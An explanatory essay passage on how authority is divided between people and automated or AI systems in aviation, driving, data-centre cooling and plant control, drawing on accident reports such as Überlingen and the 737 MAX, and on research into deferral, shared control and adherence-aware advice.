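A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both while his colleague rested, a practice the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated for years. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

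| Seconds before impact | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the crew begins to comply 2 seconds later | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the crew pushes the nose down |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent | |
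| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |

Three seconds after the advisory, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column, but pushed it forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, to the right, when it was on their left. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

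The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who had poorer information than TCAS. He had noticed the conflict late, and he did not know what TCAS had advised either aircraft to do. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisories and still died, because coordinated advice works reliably only if neither crew does the opposite. So a crew's right to override TCAS also affects everyone in the other aircraft, who have no say in how that right is used.

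The rules, which BFU found incomplete and partly contradictory, were partly to blame. Albright (2012) reports in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that under US regulations, pilots were to follow TCAS over a controller, while the regulations of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, did not address the conflict. He also describes a warning seventeen months before the collision, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS.

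According to OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews and operators, ICAO now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall. They must follow it even if a controller has told them to do something else. The German investigators' report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, describes TCAS as a "last line of defence" with only one procedure, which is to follow the advisory. The captain keeps formal command, but for about half a minute the crew's job is to fly the manoeuvre TCAS selects.

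### Pilots often don't comply

Requiring pilots to obey advisories doesn't ensure that they do. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a study for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They used a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. Drozdowski and Michalski report in a summary, *What's Going On Up There?*, that pilots followed only 38 per cent of these advisories. In 34 per cent of cases the aircraft moved in the opposite direction, according to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder that the international federations of pilots and controllers issued after the study.

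The 38 per cent figure makes pilots look worse than they are. Standard guidance allows five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds of normal acceleration to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who followed the guidance exactly would need 8.1 seconds and would narrowly fail a check at eight. Compliance was much better after 12 seconds, though pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

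Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. Even with this generous margin, about half of pilots did not reach the required rate when TCAS told them to climb or descend, and up to 22 per cent went the wrong way, according to FlightGlobal. The radar data don't show why. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe, which would be a broken-leg case. Others may have been startled or confused. But vertical separation improved when pilots followed the advisory correctly and worsened when they did not, so on average, departing from the advice did not make the encounters safer.

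Airbus describes a function that connects TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, to the autopilot and to the display that guides manual flying, to help crews follow advisories correctly. On the A380 and A350, the autopilot can fly the avoidance manoeuvre without pilot action. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus was partly worried that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. Pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and fly manually.

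Automatic execution may not help in every encounter. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of test runs. Automation raised the rate of full compliance but made compliance much worse in crossing climbs, where one aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. A pilot who sees the aircraft heading towards the traffic may well be tempted to intervene. The study's training programme also improved compliance, so automation isn't the only remedy for poor responses.

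### Terrain warnings and automatic recovery

When an airliner is about to fly into terrain, the ground-proximity warning system tells the pilots to pull up but leaves the decision to them. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia received such a warning 38 seconds before it hit Mount Salak. The captain thought the terrain database was wrong and switched the warning system off. All 45 people on board died. Indonesian investigators concluded that the crew could have avoided the mountain by acting within 24 seconds of the first warning. The crew therefore had enough time, but the captain used his authority to reject a correct warning.

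Fighter pilots can also lose consciousness in a hard turn, and then no warning can help them. In 2014 the US Air Force began to equip its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls to avoid a crash. Its computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery at that moment, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When almost no margin is left, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot.

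In 2016 a student on a training flight over Arizona passed out in a turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground faster than sound. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he could not respond. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. By 2019 the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least seven pilots.

The designers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, their second that it not get in the pilot's way, and only their third that it prevent collisions. This ranking is why it waits so long to act. Pilots fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted ordinary low flying.

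The pilot can cancel a recovery with a switch on the control stick, so the machine can decide in an emergency while she keeps the final say. A pilot who does nothing after a warning hits the ground, whereas one who does nothing during an automatic recovery survives. Only a pilot who is conscious enough to press the switch can stop the manoeuvre. This change in what happens by default is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation.

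### Data-centre cooling

Google's data centres differ from cars and aircraft because temperatures there change slowly enough for operators to think. In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind reported that a system of neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. The system was an AI adviser that recommended settings for equipment such as pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which operators checked and carried out.

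In 2018 DeepMind announced that a new version of its AI system was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Operators had told the developers that the earlier version's recommendations taught them useful practices, such as spreading the load over more machines, but took too much effort to carry out. Every five minutes, the new system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the best of those that meet the safety limits. It can make 288 decisions a day, more than anyone would want to review by hand.

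DeepMind reported energy savings of 12 per cent when the system first took control and about 30 per cent some months later, as it learned from more data. The earlier system, which only advised operators, had achieved up to 40 per cent, so these figures don't show that direct control saves more energy than advice. The company had confined the new system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Direct control freed up operators' time and meant that savings no longer depended on their carrying out each recommendation.

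The controller discards actions if its confidence in their predicted effects is low, and it checks each choice against limits that the operators have set. The local control system then checks the instruction again before carrying it out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the plant then returns to its conventional automatic rules. This makes overriding easy, because an operator who distrusts the AI doesn't have to run the cooling by hand.

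### The 737 MAX

The strongest evidence against machine authority comes from two accidents. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea soon after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

Both aircraft had MCAS, software that Boeing added because the MAX's large engines affected how it handled when its nose was high. In that situation, MCAS would push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted only in manual flight with the wing flaps up. Supporters of machine authority would let a machine act in this kind of narrow, defined situation.

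The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down although nothing was wrong with the aircraft's attitude. When the pilots used their electric trim switches to raise the nose, MCAS paused and then pushed it down again. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to his copilot.

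Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and cut power to the stabiliser motor. But its manuals did not tell airline crews about MCAS, and the faulty sensor also set off other warnings that the crews had to deal with at the same time. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had used the cut-out switches and landed safely, after a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped them. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but these also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, and at that speed the forces on the tail were too great for the crew to turn the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

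In the inequality comparing advice with automatic action, *F* is now as large as *H*, because a false intervention can destroy the aircraft just as a missed emergency can. Airliners in service also very rarely needed MCAS, so a faulty sensor could easily make most MCAS interventions false. Under those conditions, a person's chance to refuse is very valuable.

### How defenders of machine authority reply

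Defenders say the accidents discredit a bad design, and that a machine should act by itself only if its scope is narrow, its sensing is redundant and people have a clear way to disengage it. Boeing's repairs, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, roughly followed these principles. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

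A narrow scope has to limit how much the machine can do as well as when it can act. MCAS could act only in defined situations from the start, but during development Boeing increased how far it could move the stabiliser each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the original software could repeat the movement indefinitely. An automatic brake can also act wrongly by reacting to a shadow, but it usually releases within a second or two. The car behind may still not stop in time, and NHTSA is now asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking as part of its proposed change to the rule.

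Redundant sensors reduce false interventions, but designers must still decide what the machine should do when the sensors disagree. MCAS can switch itself off, because a normal flight doesn't need it. An automatic brake that did the same would leave the driver unprotected in some real emergencies, perhaps in darkness, where current systems already perform poorly. Designers therefore first have to decide whether a false intervention or a missed one is worse.

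The way to disengage is the weakest part of the reply, because it depends on a person acting in situations where people respond badly. A fighter pilot can cancel a recovery with one switch and still has an aircraft she can fly. A data-centre operator who leaves AI control gets a conventional automatic system instead. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches, but by then they lacked the strength to undo what the machine had done. An override has to work after the machine has made its mistake, and designers can establish that only by testing it with ordinary crews, in an aircraft already out of trim and with other alarms sounding.

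## The case for moving authority from case to case

The evidence from automatic brakes supports letting the machine decide, but the MCAS crashes are evidence against it. Some researchers conclude that no fixed rule about final authority can be right, and that the person or the machine should decide each case depending on which is better placed to do so.

One version of this view assigns authority in advance, by type of task. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, would let AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks. On complex, high-risk tasks, a person would lead and the AI would supply counterarguments. But cases within one task can also differ. A pilot has time to think about an engine warning early in the take-off run, but not near take-off speed. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to decide who has authority while a system is running.

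Moving authority from case to case requires a person or a program to allocate the cases, and the allocator then has a kind of final authority. For example, if a computer determines when a pilot may decide, the pilot has authority only when the computer's rules allow it.

### Machine-initiated transfer during take-off

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilots should stop if the plane is below V1, a speed the crew works out before each flight. At or above V1, they should take off and then make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. The rule is simple, but pilots have only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles.

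The systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki built a probability model of this decision, which he summarises in *Adaptive Automation* (2003). In the model, the sensor sometimes gives a false alert, so the engine may not have failed. The pilot may judge the situation correctly, judge it wrongly, or hesitate. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 alerts before V1 are genuine and 200 are false. A computer that stops the aircraft at every alert makes 200 needless stops. If each is a loss of 1 unit, the computer's total loss is 200. The pilot does better on false alerts, but she sometimes hesitates.

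| True state | What the pilot does | Number of alerts | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failed | Stops promptly | 700 | 0 |
| Engine failed | Wrongly continues | 20 | 2 |
| Engine failed | Hesitates | 80 | *L* |
| False alert | Rightly continues | 140 | 0 |
| False alert | Stops needlessly | 40 | 1 |
| False alert | Hesitates | 20 | *L* |

The pilot's total cost is 80 + 100*L*, so the computer should decide when *L* is greater than 1.2. More generally, the machine should take over if

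*h* × *L* > (1 − *g*) × *N* − *E*

Here *h* is the share of alerts on which the pilot hesitates, *L* is the loss from hesitating, *g* is the share of alerts that are genuine, and *N* is the loss from a needless stop. *E* is the pilot's average loss per alert from the decisions she makes in time, 0.08 in this example.

Far below V1, *L* is close to zero because plenty of runway remains, so the pilot should decide. Just below V1, a pilot who hesitates may start braking too late and run off the end. If *L* is then 50, leaving the decision to her costs 5,080 units instead of 200. A pilot who never hesitated would do better than the computer at any speed, if the other costs stayed the same.

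Inagaki's own result also supports moving authority from case to case. The pilot must have authority when the aircraft's speed is far below V1, and the computer must have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the situation. In the original 2000 paper, Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

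Inagaki's model is a strong argument against a fixed rule, but a computer that handles engine failures would cover only part of the problem. According to OPSGROUP's *Go/No-Go*, engine problems have historically accounted for less than a quarter of high-speed rejected take-offs. Other causes include burst tyres, bird strikes, vibration and steering problems. Some of these can feel like an engine failure, which is one reason the pilot in the model may misjudge what is happening.

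Better advice is an alternative to transferring authority. When an "Engine failure" message appears, a pilot should stop if the aircraft has not reached V1 and go if it has, so the pilot has to interpret the message under pressure. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better than the usual caution message. They also warned that such advice is "time-fragile", meaning it can become wrong within moments, which may affect how far pilots trust it. Inagaki later wrote that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority did.

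Aircraft makers have so far chosen advisory systems. Airbus' *How to make takeoff safer* (2024) describes a function on the A380 and A350 that measures the aircraft's actual performance during the take-off run and alerts the crew to reject the take-off if performance is too poor.

### The same argument for a driver

In 2012 Inagaki and Sheridan applied similar reasoning to cars. Their computer makes two checks. It first judges whether the traffic is dangerous, for example because the car ahead is braking hard, and then whether the driver is already responding. Either check can be wrong. If the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing, the chances of preventing a crash are

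automatic braking: P(detects danger) × P(detects that the driver is not braking)

warning: the same product × P(driver responds in time)

If the computer detects 95 per cent of dangers and 98 per cent of inactive drivers, automatic braking prevents 93 per cent of crashes involving inactive drivers. With the same detection rates, a warning that 60 per cent of drivers act on prevents 56 per cent. Both systems mistake safe traffic for danger equally often. The computer could reduce these false alarms by waiting until it is more certain of the danger, but a driver who gets only a warning would then have less time to react. Waiting is therefore more suitable for automatic braking than for a warning system.

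These models assume that the computer triggers the transfer, but the evidence on whether it should is mixed. In one experiment that Inagaki reviews, people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose whether to switch on automation for another task. In another, letting the computer do the switching worked better when the workload could change suddenly. Tired participants were also less likely to switch on automation when they should have used it. One explanation for such results comes from William Rouse, who helped develop the idea of adaptive automation in the 1970s. He argued that people who badly need help have little attention to spare for requesting and supervising it.

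The best arrangement can also depend on whether the aim is speed or a low workload. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear plant. One step was to close off the coolant flow in a pipe. The work was finished soonest at level 6 of the ten-level scale, where the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it in time. But the operator's mental workload was lowest at level 7, where the machine acts and then informs her.

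### Deferral

In deferral the transfer usually goes the other way, from the AI to a person. (Related systems leave every decision to the person and choose only when to offer advice.)

A simple design would pass on any case in which the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. In 2018 the computer scientists David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel pointed out that this ignores the person at the other end. An AI that is unsure should still keep the case if the person would do worse. Their method, called learning to defer, trains the AI to minimise the loss of the whole arrangement. For each case, this is

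loss = (1 − *d*) × (AI's loss) + *d* × (person's loss + *c*)

The variable *d* is 1 if the AI passes the case on and 0 if it decides the case itself, and *c* is the penalty for asking the person. Because training also counts the person's errors, the AI can specialise in cases where she is weak and focus less on those she will handle anyway.

One technical difficulty is that *d* jumps between 0 and 1, while the usual training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag solved this by treating "pass it on" as one more possible answer. If *y* is the correct answer to a case, their training loss is

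−log *p*(*y*) − *m* × log *p*(pass)

Here *p*(*y*) and *p*(pass) are the probabilities that the AI gives to the correct answer and to passing the case on, and *m* is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 otherwise. The first term trains the AI to learn the answer, and the second trains it to pass on cases that the person gets right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best possible rule for deferring.

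Consider a plant with 100 alarms, 80 routine and 20 unusual, where a wrong diagnosis costs 100 units and asking the operator costs 4.

| | Routine alarm | Unusual alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 2% | 30% |
| Operator's error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Expected cost if the AI decides | 2 | 30 |
| Expected cost if the operator decides | 9 | 14 |

The AI should therefore decide the routine alarms and pass the unusual ones to the operator. Over all 100 alarms, the total cost is 440 with this deferral, compared with 760 if the AI decides everything and 1,000 if the operator does. Deferral also achieves complementarity, because it leads to fewer errors (3.6) than either the AI alone (7.6) or the operator alone (6).

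This result depends on the AI recognising which alarms are unusual and the operator remaining good at handling them. If her error rate on unusual alarms rose above 26 per cent, perhaps because she was tired or out of practice, passing them to her would do more harm than good.

Research on medical care suggests that the best rule may be more complicated than "decide when confident, ask when unsure". Afroogh and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dai and Singh of how to use AI in treating patients with different levels of risk. For low-risk patients, AI worked best as a gatekeeper, screening patients first. For high-risk patients, it worked best as a second opinion after a specialist. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, it was better not to use AI at all.

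Dividing cases is harder in control because each decision changes the next case. If an operator takes over for one step and handles a fault in her own way, the AI may have to control a plant in a state its own actions would never have produced. Researchers have adapted deferral to such sequences, with the person acting in some states and the AI in the others. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) relate their method to this work in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, but they don't divide cases between the person and the AI.

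### Shared control through touch

When a lane-keeping system nudges the steering wheel, it and the driver share authority, with no clear division between them. The driver feels the system's advice as a force on her hands and can follow it or push back. Engineers call this haptic shared control, from the Greek word for touch.

A rough model treats the driver's arms and the steering motor as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards a preferred angle:

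wheel angle = (*k*₁ × *θ*₁ + *k*₂ × *θ*₂) / (*k*₁ + *k*₂)

The driver wants the wheel at angle *θ*₁ and holds it there with stiffness *k*₁, while the motor pulls it towards *θ*₂ with stiffness *k*₂. Suppose the driver wants to go straight, at 0 degrees, and the motor pulls towards 10 degrees. If her arms are three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel turns 2.5 degrees. If she tenses her arms to nine times the motor's stiffness, it turns only 1 degree, and if she relaxes them to half the motor's stiffness, it turns 6.7 degrees.

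Basing authority on the driver's grip is attractive mainly because authority then shifts continuously, without anyone having to press a switch. But grip is a poor measure of judgment, because a driver may hold the wheel tightly when she is startled and loosely when she is daydreaming.

When the two really disagree, the outcome depends on how the designers limited each side's force. Inagaki and Sheridan compare two designs for a driver who starts to change lanes without seeing a faster car coming up from behind. In "soft protection" the wheel becomes slightly stiffer than usual, and the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. In "hard protection" the car ignores her steering for a while. The chances of preventing a crash are

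hard protection: P(detects the lane change) × P(detects danger)

soft protection: the same product × P(driver gives up the lane change)

Hard protection is therefore at least as good at preventing this crash. But if the computer has misjudged the traffic, hard protection blocks a safe manoeuvre that the driver may need, whereas she can override soft protection. Both types have an advantage over a warning sound when the driver isn't planning to change lanes, because she doesn't turn the wheel and so never notices a false activation.

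In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, in which the computer blocks the driver's action, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer in the experiments was assumed never to misjudge the traffic or the driver, so drivers on real roads would have more reason to object.

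A design in which neither the person nor the machine yields can be disastrous. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. On the final approach, the pilot accidentally selected the go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs. He decided to land anyway but did not cancel the mode correctly. He pushed the nose down with the elevator, a movable surface at the tail, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise the nose. Each counteracted the other's input, and the aircraft stalled.

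A motor too weak to overpower an ordinary driver avoids such a struggle, but then a mistaken driver always wins too.

### Narrowing the menu

Deferral and haptic steering both require someone to judge when to rely on the other party. Straitouri and colleagues tried to remove this requirement. In their system, the AI narrows the available actions to a short list, called an action set, and the person must choose from it. Level 3 of the ten-level scale describes something similar, but its short list is normally advice.

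The AI builds the set in three steps:

1. It scores every possible action by how well it expects things to turn out, and rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0.
2. It adds a small random amount, *W*, to all the scores except the best one.
3. It includes the best action and every other action whose score is then within a margin *ε* of the best.

In symbols, action *j* is in the set if

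*q*ⱼ + *W* ≥ *q*₁ − *ε*

where *q*₁ is the best score. Suppose five fires are burning, and the AI's scores for putting out each one are 1, 0.96, 0.91, 0.60 and 0. With *ε* = 0.10, the person may choose among the first three. With *ε* = 0 she can nearly always choose only the AI's favourite, and with *ε* = 1 she can choose any fire.

The random amount makes *ε* easier to tune. Without it, a tiny change in *ε* could suddenly add an option to the set. With the amount of randomness that Straitouri and colleagues used, and *ε* = 0.08, the third fire is in the set about a third of the time. They proved that this makes average performance change gradually with *ε*, so a poor result at one setting is also evidence against nearby settings.

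The tuning method uses this fact to gradually narrow the search for the ideal margin. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and lets people play at the midpoint of each half. It drops any interval whose average result is so far below the best that it is unlikely to contain the ideal margin, then halves the remaining intervals and tests the new midpoints with more plays.

The method's settings range from the AI effectively deciding alone to the person deciding alone. This gives it an unusual guarantee that, if the search finds the best setting, the average result can't be worse than at either extreme, at least for people and situations like those in the tuning data.

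### The wildfire game

To test the system, Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online, who each played ten rounds of a firefighting game. The map was a forest of 100 tiles. On each turn the player chose one burning tile to put out, and then the fires spread at random to neighbouring tiles, more easily where there were more trees. A fire the player didn't put out burned out after three turns. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

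The AI had learned from 150,000 simulated games and played much better than people did on their own. In the supported rounds, the game faded out the burning tiles outside the action set, and players could not select them.

On a measure based on how many tiles caught fire, players with the system did 29.65 per cent better at the best setting than players without it, and 2.31 per cent better than the AI alone. If unaided players lost 50 tiles, players with the system would lose about 35 and the AI about 36. Letting the AI play by itself could therefore have achieved nearly all of the improvement over unaided play, but the person's choice still added a small gain. The best results came with *ε* between 0.08 and 0.12, when people could choose only among options that the AI scored almost equally.

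The players had the same map as the AI, so their contribution can't have come from extra information, as it does in the broken-leg cases. They seem to have been slightly better at choosing among options the AI rated almost equally.

The gain over the AI was statistically significant, but Straitouri and colleagues identified the best setting from the same plays they used to measure its advantage, which usually overstates that advantage slightly. They acknowledge that they tested only one toy game and that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety.

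Tuning is the harder problem for real systems. In one demonstration, the search could use up to 30,000 plays, more than the whole experiment contained. A grid operator can't let thousands of real faults run their course to find the best *ε*, so tuning would have to happen in a simulator, with operators who behave there as they do at work.

The system also removes the main safeguard that defenders of human authority want. If a broken sensor causes the AI to leave out the right action, an operator who knows about the fault still can't choose that action. Designers could add a "none of these" button, but the operator would then have to judge when to press it, which is the kind of judgment the method was meant to make unnecessary.

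### Authority and effort

All these calculations treat a person's error rate as a fixed number. In a 2020 paper, the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans argued that the rate depends partly on who decides. In their model, an organisation can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims more closely, but the person must make an effort to find out which option is best, and she has less reason to do so if her view won't count. An organisation that needs her effort may therefore do better to let her decide. It may even invest less in making the AI reliable, because a very good AI would leave her little to do.

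Suppose checking the instruments takes an operator 3 units of effort and is worth 10 units if she makes the decision. If she decides every case, she checks. But if the AI decides four cases out of five, and she learns which ones are hers only when it is too late to check, checking is worth 2 units on average, so she stops. If the designers measured her 10 per cent error rate on unusual alarms while she was checking every case, that rate may no longer hold.

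Telling the operator early which cases she will decide restores her incentive to prepare for them. This works well if each case is self-contained, such as a maintenance decision with a day's notice. It works less well for a driver, because she learns much of what she needs to know by watching the road before she takes over.

Athey, Bryan and Gans offer a theory of organisations and no evidence about control rooms, where professional pride or fear of an accident may keep operators checking anyway. Their argument is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to give each case to the better decision-maker, because how cases are allocated can change which decision-maker is better.

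### Confusion about who is in charge

When authority moves by itself, people have one more thing to keep track of and can become confused about who holds it. Ordinary automation already causes similar confusion. In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg after the pilot, who intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, left the autopilot in a mode that treated his entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The crew didn't notice until the last second, according to Inagaki.

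Drivers have less training than pilots and may be easier to confuse. Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control is following another car when a third cuts in between them. If the driver wrongly believes that the system has detected the third car, she waits for the system to brake, and the car doesn't slow down.

Rapid switching is another problem. Excessively short cycles disrupted performance in an experiment where a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. According to a review of adaptive automation from the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, USAARL, badly managed transitions can be catastrophic.

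Supporters reply that designers can make transfers rarer and more obvious. Inagaki and two colleagues proposed an extra step on the ten-level scale, level 6.5, at which the machine tells the person what it is about to do and then does it. The machine doesn't wait for a veto, as it does at level 6, so the announcement adds almost no delay. Inagaki also wants displays to show what the machine has detected, so that the driver can see whether the cruise control is following the right car. This should reduce confusion, though a person can miss a display as easily as a warning.

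### Late handovers

A machine can compensate for a growing problem without alerting its operators until it has almost no control left to hand over. In 1985 a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust while the crew concentrated on the falling airspeed. When the captain finally disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet.

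People also come to rely on being told when to take over. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) reports an experiment in which 20 students used a cruise control that could brake only gently. For seven trials in a row, an alert told them whenever the car ahead was braking too hard for the system. The alert failed to appear in the next trial, and they responded significantly late.

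Giving the machine more to do can make the next handover harder. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* describes a flight-simulator study of a maritime surveillance mission. With one autopilot, the operator had to step in to keep the aircraft away from enemy ships. The second avoided the ships by itself, which reduced damage to the aircraft but made missions longer. Operators were also less engaged with the second autopilot. Under high workload, 44 per cent of participants passed a test of whether they were following the situation with the second autopilot, compared with 70 per cent with the first.

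The best reply is to treat the two directions of transfer differently. A machine can take control within a fraction of a second, but a person needs time to understand what she is taking over. Emergency transfers should therefore go to the machine, and transfers to a person should happen early or while things are calm. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, returns control to the pilot only after the recovery. Deferring to a person looks more promising for a grid tool that plans up to 24 hours ahead than for a car at motorway speed.

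Some critics would abandon handovers altogether. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett criticizes aviation for treating autonomy as something that "grabs the controls" while people become passive overseers. She prefers teams in which people and machines depend on each other and share responsibility. Such teams might keep people engaged, but they still need a rule for whose action takes effect when there is only half a second to act.

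### Misjudged confidence

Deferral works only if the AI can estimate its own chance of being wrong. In the plant example, suppose an unusual alarm closely resembles a routine one. The AI estimates its expected loss at 2 and keeps the case, although the true figure is 30. The cases that most need a person tend to be those least like the training data, where the AI may also estimate its own reliability poorly.

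Engineers can partly deal with this by adding a separate check for unfamiliar data, or by comparing independent sensors, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS. They can also let the operator take back any case, which helps when she notices something the AI missed. But she then has to keep watching cases assigned to the AI, and deferral was partly meant to save her that time.

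## Advice designed for a person who may not follow it

A driver who follows only part of a satnav's short cut may end up worse off than if she had received no advice. She might, for example, leave the motorway as advised but then take her usual road at the next junction. Some engineers therefore leave the final decision to the person and design the advice to produce the best result, given what that person will probably do with it.

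### Decisions that depend on one another

The usual mathematical tool is a Markov decision process. It describes a system by its possible states, the actions available in each state, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. To compare policies, engineers add up the rewards, usually discounting later ones. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward's value halves with each step of delay.

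Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, add a person to this picture. She has a habit, which is the policy she would follow without advice, and an algorithm recommends a different policy. At each step she follows the recommendation with probability *θ*, her adherence, and otherwise does what she usually does. What actually happens is a mixture:

effective policy = *θ* × advice + (1 − *θ*) × habit

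The formula leaves open why she departs from the advice. She may distrust algorithms, want to save effort or know something the algorithm doesn't.

### When half-followed advice does harm

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use an abstract example with five states, which could describe the start-up of a chemical plant.

| State | Reward per step | Where habit leads | Where the advice leads |
|---|---|---|---|
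| 1. Cold plant | 0 | State 3 | State 2 |
| 2. New start-up procedure | 0.1 | State 5 | State 4 |
| 3. Usual start-up procedure | 0 | State 4 | State 5 |
| 4. Steady production | 1 | Stays there | Stays there |
| 5. Shutdown | 0 | Stays there | Stays there |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the operator earns 0.50 by following her habit. Production begins two steps after the start, so its rewards count as 0.25, 0.125 and so on. If she follows the advice completely, she also collects 0.1 from the new procedure, which counts as 0.05, for a total of 0.55.

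The advice for State 3 looks absurd because it turns a normal start-up into a shutdown. In the calculations of an algorithm that assumes full adherence, the plant never reaches State 3, so bad advice for that state doesn't affect the result.

Now suppose the operator follows half the recommendations. Four things can happen, each with a probability of one in four.

| First decision | Second decision | Result | Return |
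|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Follows | New procedure, then production | 0.55 |
| Follows | Ignores | New procedure, then shutdown | 0.05 |
| Ignores | Follows | Usual procedure, then shutdown | 0 |
| Ignores | Ignores | Usual procedure, then production | 0.50 |

The average is 0.275, about half of what she would earn with either policy alone. Either policy works if she follows it from start to finish, but switching between them halfway shuts down the plant.

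For any adherence, the average return is

0.55*θ*² + 0.05*θ*(1 − *θ*) + 0.50(1 − *θ*)² = 0.50 + *θ*(*θ* − 0.95)

The advice therefore beats her habit only if she follows it more than 95 per cent of the time. An operator who follows nine recommendations out of ten earns 0.455 and would do better without an adviser.

In their main text, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give a lower breakpoint, which works out at 0.90. Their appendix explains that this figure applies to the best possible advice, which also corrects the instruction for State 3. With that correction, an operator who ignores the first recommendation but follows the second reaches production safely, and the return becomes 0.50 + 0.5*θ*(*θ* − 0.90). Below 90 per cent adherence, the best advice is to do what she already does.

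### Why the loss has no upper limit

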